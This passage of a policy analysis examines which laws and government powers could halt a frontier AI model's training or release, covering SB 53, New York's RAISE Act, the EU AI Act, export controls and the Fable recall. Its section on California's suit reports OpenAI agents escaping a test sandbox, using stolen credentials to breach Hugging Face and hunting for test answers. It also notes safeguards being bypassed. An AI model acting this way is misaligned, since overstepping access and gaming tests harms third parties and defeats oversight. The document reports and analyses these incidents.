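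The Office of Emergency Services must review these reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it can't order the lab to stop. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a false statement about its risks, or doesn't follow its own framework. SB 53 doesn't mention court orders to halt training or release. The attorney general might seek one under California's older unfair competition law, which is the basis of the state's November 2026 suit against OpenAI. But no court is known to have halted a model for a breach of SB 53.

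A large developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it. A founder who had the framework loosened could therefore apparently start a training run weeks before the public saw the new version.

No SB 53 penalty was publicly known by early December 2026. The attorney general's office has been adding in-house AI expertise, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. That expertise may make cases easier to bring.

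### A lab with $2 billion and no revenue

A lab that has raised $2 billion, sells nothing, and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer but not a large one.

| Duty under SB 53 | Lab with no revenue | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and explain changes | No | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about a model at release | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments at release | No | Yes |
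| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Pay a civil penalty for breaking the publication and reporting rules | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic facts include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its dangerous capabilities. The last row matters most because the penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to large frontier developers. The lab in this example has to report a critical safety incident, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

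Even if the lab were a large developer, a $1 million penalty would be 0.05% of its funding round:

$1 million ÷ $2 billion = 0.0005

If the founder broke the framework, lied about it and hid an incident that followed, a court might count three violations, for a total of $3 million. If the training run costs $600 million and lasts 90 days, the lab spends about $6.7 million a day, so the $1 million maximum fine for one violation equals less than four hours of that spending. Bad publicity or a shareholder suit could cost the lab more than the fine.

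Safe Superintelligence (SSI) resembles this lab if its new Nvidia cluster takes it past the computing threshold. Its investors Nvidia and Alphabet each earn far more than $500 million, but an investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the lab, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. A minority stake normally isn't enough. SpaceX's revenue does count toward xAI's because SpaceX owns xAI. Thinking Machines Lab sells products but, as a private company, doesn't have to publish its revenue, so outsiders may not be able to tell which duties it has.

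The revenue test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a lab that earned its first $2 billion in 2026 would not become a large developer until January 2027, even if it had released several models by then.

Legislators chose to exempt smaller companies. They raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but they will take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

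### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the lab with no revenue. It used the same computing threshold and also required a training cost of more than $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down promptly. The developer could not have released the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon the model helped to build.

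SB 1047 would have let a lab judge the risk itself and continue without a license or anyone else's permission. But the attorney general could have asked a court to block a release that broke the rule. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used for training. For the $600 million run, that is $60 million, or 60 times the SB 53 maximum. According to Brookings, an early version would also have set up a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee the rules.

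Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He thought this could give the public false confidence while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He commissioned an expert study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025), which emphasised transparency and influenced SB 53.

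CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares later frontier bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York, and finds that none of them includes the shutdown requirement.

### New York and Illinois

New York came closer to banning dangerous releases. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

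The final law dropped the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), replaces the original article with one that closely follows SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new article defines large developers by California's revenue test instead of by computing. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Because of the revenue test, a lab with no revenue would escape most of the final law, including these penalties.

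New York's law is stricter than California's in some respects. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules, so New York could demand more information without passing another law. A large developer needs the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months.

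A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. A private lab's statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of the lab. The statute gives the office no express power to refuse a complete statement because the model is dangerous, so the requirement only partly resembles a license. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, on top of any unpaid costs, so a 90-day training run without a statement would lead to $90,000 in fines.

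CSIS reports that Illinois's recently approved law, SB 315, requires third-party evaluations, which California and New York both considered and dropped. At a founder-controlled lab, an evaluator could find and document a danger that the founder had ignored, but this would help only if someone with the power to act received the findings in time.

### What the European Union can withdraw

The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of California's compute threshold, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers of systemic-risk models must test and secure them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold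 or learning that they will reach it, so the Commission could hear about a large training run before it ends.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents and test a model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can then "request" that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined. The Commission can demand new safeguards against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern".

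According to the European Commission's guidance on the new powers, the AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, called technical compliance dialogues, and to use formal powers only when these are not enough. Before requesting a measure, the office may also open a structured dialogue. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer can offer commitments in this dialogue, which the Commission then makes binding. These steps would probably take at least weeks. They suit a model that runs on the lab's servers, because withdrawing it after release still protects people, but they do little about a model whose weights are already public.

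The Act mainly applies to models that a developer puts on the European market. A lab that trains a model in the United States and uses it only internally has probably not put it on that market, so the Commission would have little to restrict. A founder could also release the model everywhere except Europe.

The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to covering training. Developers that sign its safety chapter, as xAI did in 2025, promise to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. But the developer decides what is acceptable, so Elon Musk still controls the decision at xAI.

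The maximum fine under the EU AI Act is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with $60 billion in turnover could owe $1.8 billion, which most founders would probably take seriously. A lab with no revenue could owe at most €15 million for releasing an equally dangerous model. At recent exchange rates, that is less than 1% of a $2 billion funding round.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. The best-known change would postpone rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but the powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among those powers. No fine or forced withdrawal under them appears to have become public.

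### China's check before release

China comes closest to licensing releases. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required a security assessment and a filing for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials examine the model and its safeguards, and in practice companies wait for clearance before opening a chatbot to the public. Liang Wenfeng's control of DeepSeek doesn't let him override the regulator.

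The check focuses on banned political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms, so a model could pass it and still be good at designing weapons. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a training run or internal use needs no clearance under them.

In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Those standards could cover training, but the announcement did not give any official new power to stop it.

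### Washington and the states

The US government has tried several times to override state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them but dropped it. In an executive order that December, President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states whose laws his administration considers onerous. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think the California and New York laws could be prime targets. But an executive order can't repeal state laws, so a court would have to strike them down or Congress would have to override them.

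Supporters of a single national law worry that differing state laws will be costly and confusing. Adam Thierer testified at the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, and argued that California and New York should not set policy for everyone. This argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because the states that have regulated them chose similar rules, and New York rewrote its law to match California's.

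Overriding the state laws would leave a gap unless Congress replaced them. Trump's June 2026 order set up only voluntary testing before release. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. A House draft that month by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have suspended state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

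A draft bill that senators were negotiating in September went much further. It would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court, and would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. In exchange, the bill would override state AI laws. Senators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have, and no text had been published.

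If Congress passed such a bill, it would be the first American frontier AI law to create a formal veto that a founder couldn't outvote. The reported version covers release and doesn't mention training. It would apply only to the most capable models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. Whether it covered xAI, SSI or Thinking Machines would depend on how the final text measured capability.

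### Transparency or a license?

Supporters of transparency laws doubt that legislators can write good technical rules for a technology that changes so quickly. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for this reason. Requiring a framework adds little work for a lab that already publishes one, and once a lab's promises are public and binding, the attorney general can enforce them. Governments also learn what the labs are doing before they decide whether to write stricter rules. Transparency laws can also pass. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while more modest ones became law.

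This case assumes that someone can act on what the lab discloses. If a lab publishes an alarming risk assessment, customers may leave or investors may object, which could sway a founder who needs them. A founder with $2 billion in the bank and no customers can ignore that pressure. That founder may not have to publish the assessment, because the revenue threshold exempts the labs that depend least on the market.

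Licensing would require a lab to get permission first. CSIS notes that OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models in 2023. The main argument for licensing is that some decisions can't be reversed, so a penalty afterwards comes too late. Licensing also changes who has to act. Suppose a founder wants to publish a model's weights on Friday. Under SB 53, the lab can post its transparency report that day and go ahead. Under the Senate draft, an official would have to hear about the plan, judge the model unsafe and issue an order before Friday. Under a license requirement, the lab would have to wait for the regulator's approval, so it would have a strong reason to hand over its test results quickly.

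The arguments against licensing are serious too. A regulator needs a standard for refusing a license, but no generally accepted test shows that a model is safe enough. If officials are too cautious, they may delay models that would find new drugs or fix security flaws. Large labs can handle a long application more easily than small ones, so a license might protect the companies already ahead. That is one reason to treat OpenAI's early support for licensing with some suspicion. Officials could also refuse a license to punish a company for its politics. And an American license would not bind a foreign lab that published the weights of a similar model.

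Whether to require a licence before release depends largely on how bad an unlicensed release could be and how well a regulator could recognise the danger. If a model might help kill thousands of people and good tests exist, a few months' delay seems justified. If the tests are poor, a regulator may reject harmless models and approve dangerous ones, and its approval could make everyone else less careful.

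Licensing a training run is harder, because the regulator has no finished model to test. It could approve the run in stages, letting the lab train up to a set amount of computation and then requiring tests of the partly trained model before training continued. The lab would lose some time at each stage, and the regulator would need experts who could interpret the results within days. The regulator would also need a way to find undeclared runs, perhaps with help from compute suppliers.

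## Which other government powers have been used against a model?

No American law requires a lab to get a license before releasing a model. But in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, less than five hours after sending it a letter. The government used export rules, which normally govern what American companies may send abroad. Officials have since asked labs to limit a release and to pause a line of research, and California has sued OpenAI under laws much older than the state's AI statute.

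### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which both ran on a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was open to the public and had much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which went only to selected organizations for defensive work. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and officials had not objected.

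The recall began with a warning from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable that week, found a way around some of its safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on Thursday during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy added that the hacking skills of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

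On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

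At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes Lutnick's threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". American customers could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both off for everyone.

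Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. It sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On June 26 Lutnick let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

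Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale, as could the risk that officials would switch off the company's products again. A private lab with plenty of cash would have had less reason to settle.

### How dangerous was the flaw?

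Sacks said the flaw gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

Officials had other worries about Anthropic. The government had approved 111 organizations to use Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Amazon's warning may therefore have given officials an occasion to do what they were already considering.

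Anthropic considered the flaw minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect. Anthropic later tested other models on the software flaws in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same ones. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write one piece of attack code, and every model Anthropic tested could write it too.

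Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. If a Chinese model could do the same things, the recall kept very little of what Amazon found from Chinese intelligence.

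Amazon got past some of the safeguards within two days of the release. The government's best argument is that officials had to consider that an attacker might find a more serious weakness. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it had a specific reason to expect one. Anthropic eventually added a filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless requests.

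### Export rules and the "is informed" letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing rules that apply to everyone. But it can also send a private letter telling one company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had regularly sent these "is informed" letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China.

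Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will get hold of an item. Lutnick applied the requirement to every country, so the ban covered a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as a Russian intelligence officer.

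The ban covered the engineer because of the deemed-export rule, which treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

### Is remote use an export?

A Fable user sends a request over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. Lawyers disagree about whether the provider has exported anything.

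BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 rule, having potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the export rules, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

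Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority at least plausible. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answers might count if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. But that would justify blocking only the dangerous answers. To block all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate those answers from the rest.

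Commerce could also argue that access allows distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model a controlled release.

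The critics seem to have the better argument, since BIS's own advice supports them, but no court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, claiming that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No ruling therefore stops Commerce from sending another lab a similar letter.

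### Could the same power stop a training run?

A lab that trains a model in the United States with American staff exports nothing, so Commerce could not use these rules to forbid the training run outright. But it could bar the lab from letting foreign nationals work on the model. The legal basis would be stronger than in the Fable case, because a researcher who handles the weights receives the technology itself.

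If 40 of a lab's 100 researchers were neither citizens nor permanent residents, a letter covering the weights and training code would lock them out the same day. The run might stop at the next serious fault if nobody else could fix it. Otherwise the other 60 could probably keep it going, since a large run can continue for weeks with little human help. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could also exclude the researchers needed to solve the problem that worried the government. Safe Superintelligence would be especially exposed because it has offices in both Tel Aviv and California.

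On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce could offer a lab a similar exemption in return for a pause in training, which would give officials leverage even though the rules don't empower them to stop training.

The government would first have to learn of the danger. Amazon could test Fable because Anthropic had already released it, but outsiders cannot test a half-trained model on a lab's private servers. The government would have to rely on a warning from the lab, one of its employees or a supplier with unusual access.

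A founder could also prepare for an export letter by developing a way to check users' nationality. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has updated its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship information. A lab with a working check could obey the letter and keep serving Americans, some of whom might also misuse the model. Or the founder could publish the weights before a letter arrived. The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and nobody could recall the copies.

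### Voluntary review and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the recall, President Trump signed the executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models. A lab may give the government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The review focuses on cyberattacks and other threats to national security.

The recall made it riskier for a lab to refuse. An administration official told Axios that any future model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. Another person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

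Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because officials had asked it to limit the launch. It had shared the partners' names with the government. Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". No export letter to OpenAI has become public, so the company appears to have followed a request that had no legal force of its own, knowing what had happened when Anthropic refused one.

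By December the reviews may have become much stricter. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". The article doesn't identify the models or the legal power involved. If the account is right, the government has something close to a veto over some releases, with no published standards or known way to appeal.

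### The pause in cryptography research

The NSA has also asked labs to pause research on a dangerous capability before it reaches any product. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, and the agency asked them to pause that work. The New York Times made the request public in early December.

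Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on December 5. According to Anthropic (2026), researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies did not announce a pause. But a December 7 Reuters story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two people who said all three labs had already stopped. One said Anthropic had held off since October, and Google's work reportedly stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every lab had complied.

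The NSA is considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be binding rules or who would enforce them. Some foreign researchers could lose access to their own results. Altman has said the government is right to decide how labs handle such work. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters he expects the effort to fail because foreign labs can do the same research.

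The pause shows that a government request can stop one kind of research for weeks, even at several competing labs. But the NSA knew what to ask for because the labs had reported their findings. A founder who kept such a discovery secret might never receive a request, and if a founder refused to pause, the agency would have to find a legal power to compel it. The labs could also keep training general models, which might get better at breaking codes anyway as they improve at mathematics.

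### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in gave California a reason to act against a lab for what happened during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. In late August OpenAI conceded that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

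California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and on November 16 sued OpenAI's company and the nonprofit above it, whose safety committee can halt OpenAI's releases. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 testing incidents in which agents escaped its control, but had made only 27 of them public.

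OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta's suit invokes California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law as well as SB 53, which mostly governs what labs publish and report. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so it can cover misleading claims about safety and perhaps reckless testing. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares, and a court can order whoever is responsible to remove the danger. Neither law has a revenue threshold, so Bonta could in principle use them against a lab such as Safe Superintelligence, which escapes most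 of SB 53.

He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the violations. He also seeks $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI could easily pay that, so the court's orders would matter much more. A judge might require OpenAI to isolate its tests better, or forbid certain tests until it improved its monitoring. Press accounts of the complaint mention no request to halt a particular model or training run. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company did not harm the public at large, and Bonta would have to persuade the court that the danger is wider and continuing.

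The court had not ruled by early December. Bonta filed the suit 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, well after OpenAI had restarted its largest training run.

### Speed and due process

Federal courts have ruled on an earlier dispute between the government and Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In late February and early March 2026, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it.

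In April a federal appeals court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. The judges gave more weight to the military's needs than to "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In August district judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had acted unlawfully and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Her order describes the government's record as "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

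| Government action | How quickly it took effect | What courts had decided by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain label on Anthropic | At once | A district judge ruled it unlawful after six months |
| Export letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | In under five hours | Nothing, because the customer dropped its suit |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | At launch | No known case |
| NSA request on cryptography | Unclear | No known case |
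| California's suit against OpenAI | Not yet | No ruling |

If Fable had been about to help someone attack the banking system, a recall within hours would have been far better than a careful hearing. But the recall's speed left Anthropic little chance to correct a mistake. A member of the British Parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain also lost a tool they were using.

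In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had for the recall, whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, and whether it had skipped a notice process that the 2018 act requires. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by law. Such a law could keep most of the speed by letting officials suspend a model for a few days before having to justify the order to a judge.

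Heavy-handed use of these powers could also make them less effective. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the recall might discourage labs from being open with the government. The NSA's request on cryptography depended on that openness.

### A founder with friends in government

The Commerce Department can send an export letter, but nobody can easily force it to, so a founder with powerful friends may only need officials to do nothing.

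Some evidence suggests that politics affected the Fable recall. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of scaring people about AI to win favorable regulation, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Five days after the shutdown, Altman sat next to Trump at a meeting of world leaders in France, while Amodei sat across the room. There is also evidence against political influence. Officials said that no other model was as capable as Mythos, and they soon asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and Google to stop its cryptography research. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic received an order, but by Sacks's account it had first turned down a request.

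The government would find it harder to act against Elon Musk. He spent more than $250 million supporting Trump's 2024 campaign and worked for the administration the following year, before the two men fell out in public. The government relies on SpaceX to launch astronauts and military satellites, so officials might hesitate to confront him over Grok. But SpaceX also depends on government contracts, so officials could press Musk privately. Thinking Machines Lab has no comparable leverage over the government, and an export letter could immediately bar its foreign researchers from their own work.

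Allies in the federal government would not protect a founder from a state attorney general. Bonta sued OpenAI despite Altman's good relations with the White House, and he can sue another lab without a federal official's permission. But his suit will move slowly through court, and a founder with federal protection could release several more models before it ends.

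## What can outsiders learn about how a private lab is governed?

Customers, journalists and researchers have to rely on what a private lab files or publishes and on what leaks. These sources can show what kind of company the lab is and how many votes its shares carry, but they rarely show who could stop a particular model. An attorney general can also demand the lab's internal documents. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company told state investigators about dozens of testing incidents that it had not made public.

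### What a private lab has to file

Every American corporation files a charter with the state where it is incorporated, and in Delaware anyone can order a copy for a fee. The charter must state the voting rights of each class of shares, and a Delaware company can give one director extra votes only through its charter. Start-ups that follow the National Venture Capital Association's model documents also use the charter for their investors' protective provisions, which let investors block certain decisions. If an investor had won a veto over training or release, it might be in the public record. But a charter doesn't name the shareholders, so a reader can learn that some shares carry 100 votes each without learning who owns them.

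Outsiders know about Mira Murati's weighted board vote at Thinking Machines Lab and the founding team's shares with 100 votes each only from press accounts of deal terms in spring 2025. If the lab is a Delaware company, as most venture-funded start-ups are, both provisions would have to be in its charter. Should either be missing from the charter, the terms now in force differ from the ones the press described.

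Private companies that sell shares under the most common exemption from registration send the Securities and Exchange Commission a short notice called Form D. It is due within 15 days of the first sale and lists the directors, the executive officers, the amount the company wants to raise and the amount it has sold. In its December 2023 notice, for example, xAI reported selling about $135 million out of a planned $1 billion. The form doesn't cover voting rights, and a company can avoid filing it by relying on a different exemption.

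A lab's business partners sometimes have to disclose more than the lab does. OpenAI's computing contract with CoreWeave became public because CoreWeave is a listed company. SpaceX's prospectus gave the price and notice period of its deal with Anthropic while Anthropic was still private.

### How xAI dropped its benefit status unnoticed

xAI began in March 2023 as an ordinary Nevada corporation. In April it amended its charter to become a benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it amended the charter again and gave up that status. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, gives these dates and cites research by a legal group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST).

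The news came out in August 2025, about 15 months after the second amendment. In the meantime, xAI had sued OpenAI and told the court it was a "Nevada benefit corporation", first in November 2024 and most recently in May 2025. The public record doesn't show whether its lawyers made this claim by mistake.

Anyone who thought to look could have got the amendment from the state during those 15 months. The case is a good reason to check a lab's latest charter rather than trust how the lab describes itself, even in a court filing.

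xAI also escaped a duty to publish. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and to publish a report. The report could leave out proprietary information, and benefit status gives outsiders no power to stop a model, so the public probably lost only a little information. Since then it has gained much more, because SpaceX's 2026 prospectus explains in detail how Elon Musk controls the company that owns xAI.

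### What lawsuits and leaks add

Benchmark's 2017 complaint against Travis Kalanick described Uber's board seats and voting arrangements while Uber was still private. Zico Kolter testified about the safety committee in Musk's suit against OpenAI. In a deposition for the same suit, Ilya Sutskever described a 52-page memo about Sam Altman that he had sent to OpenAI's outside directors before they dismissed Altman. His testimony became public about two years after the dismissal.

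Witnesses in a lawsuit testify under oath, so their evidence is usually more reliable than a company's public statements. But it arrives late and covers only what the parties are fighting about. Judges can also seal documents, and arbitration, where Benchmark's case ended up, is private.

xAI is also challenging a California law in court that requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. A district court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), LASST and 28 scholars and civil society groups have asked the appeals court to uphold that decision. A training data summary would not show who controls a lab, but the case raises a free-speech question, and a win for xAI might make it harder for states to require other disclosures, such as safety frameworks.

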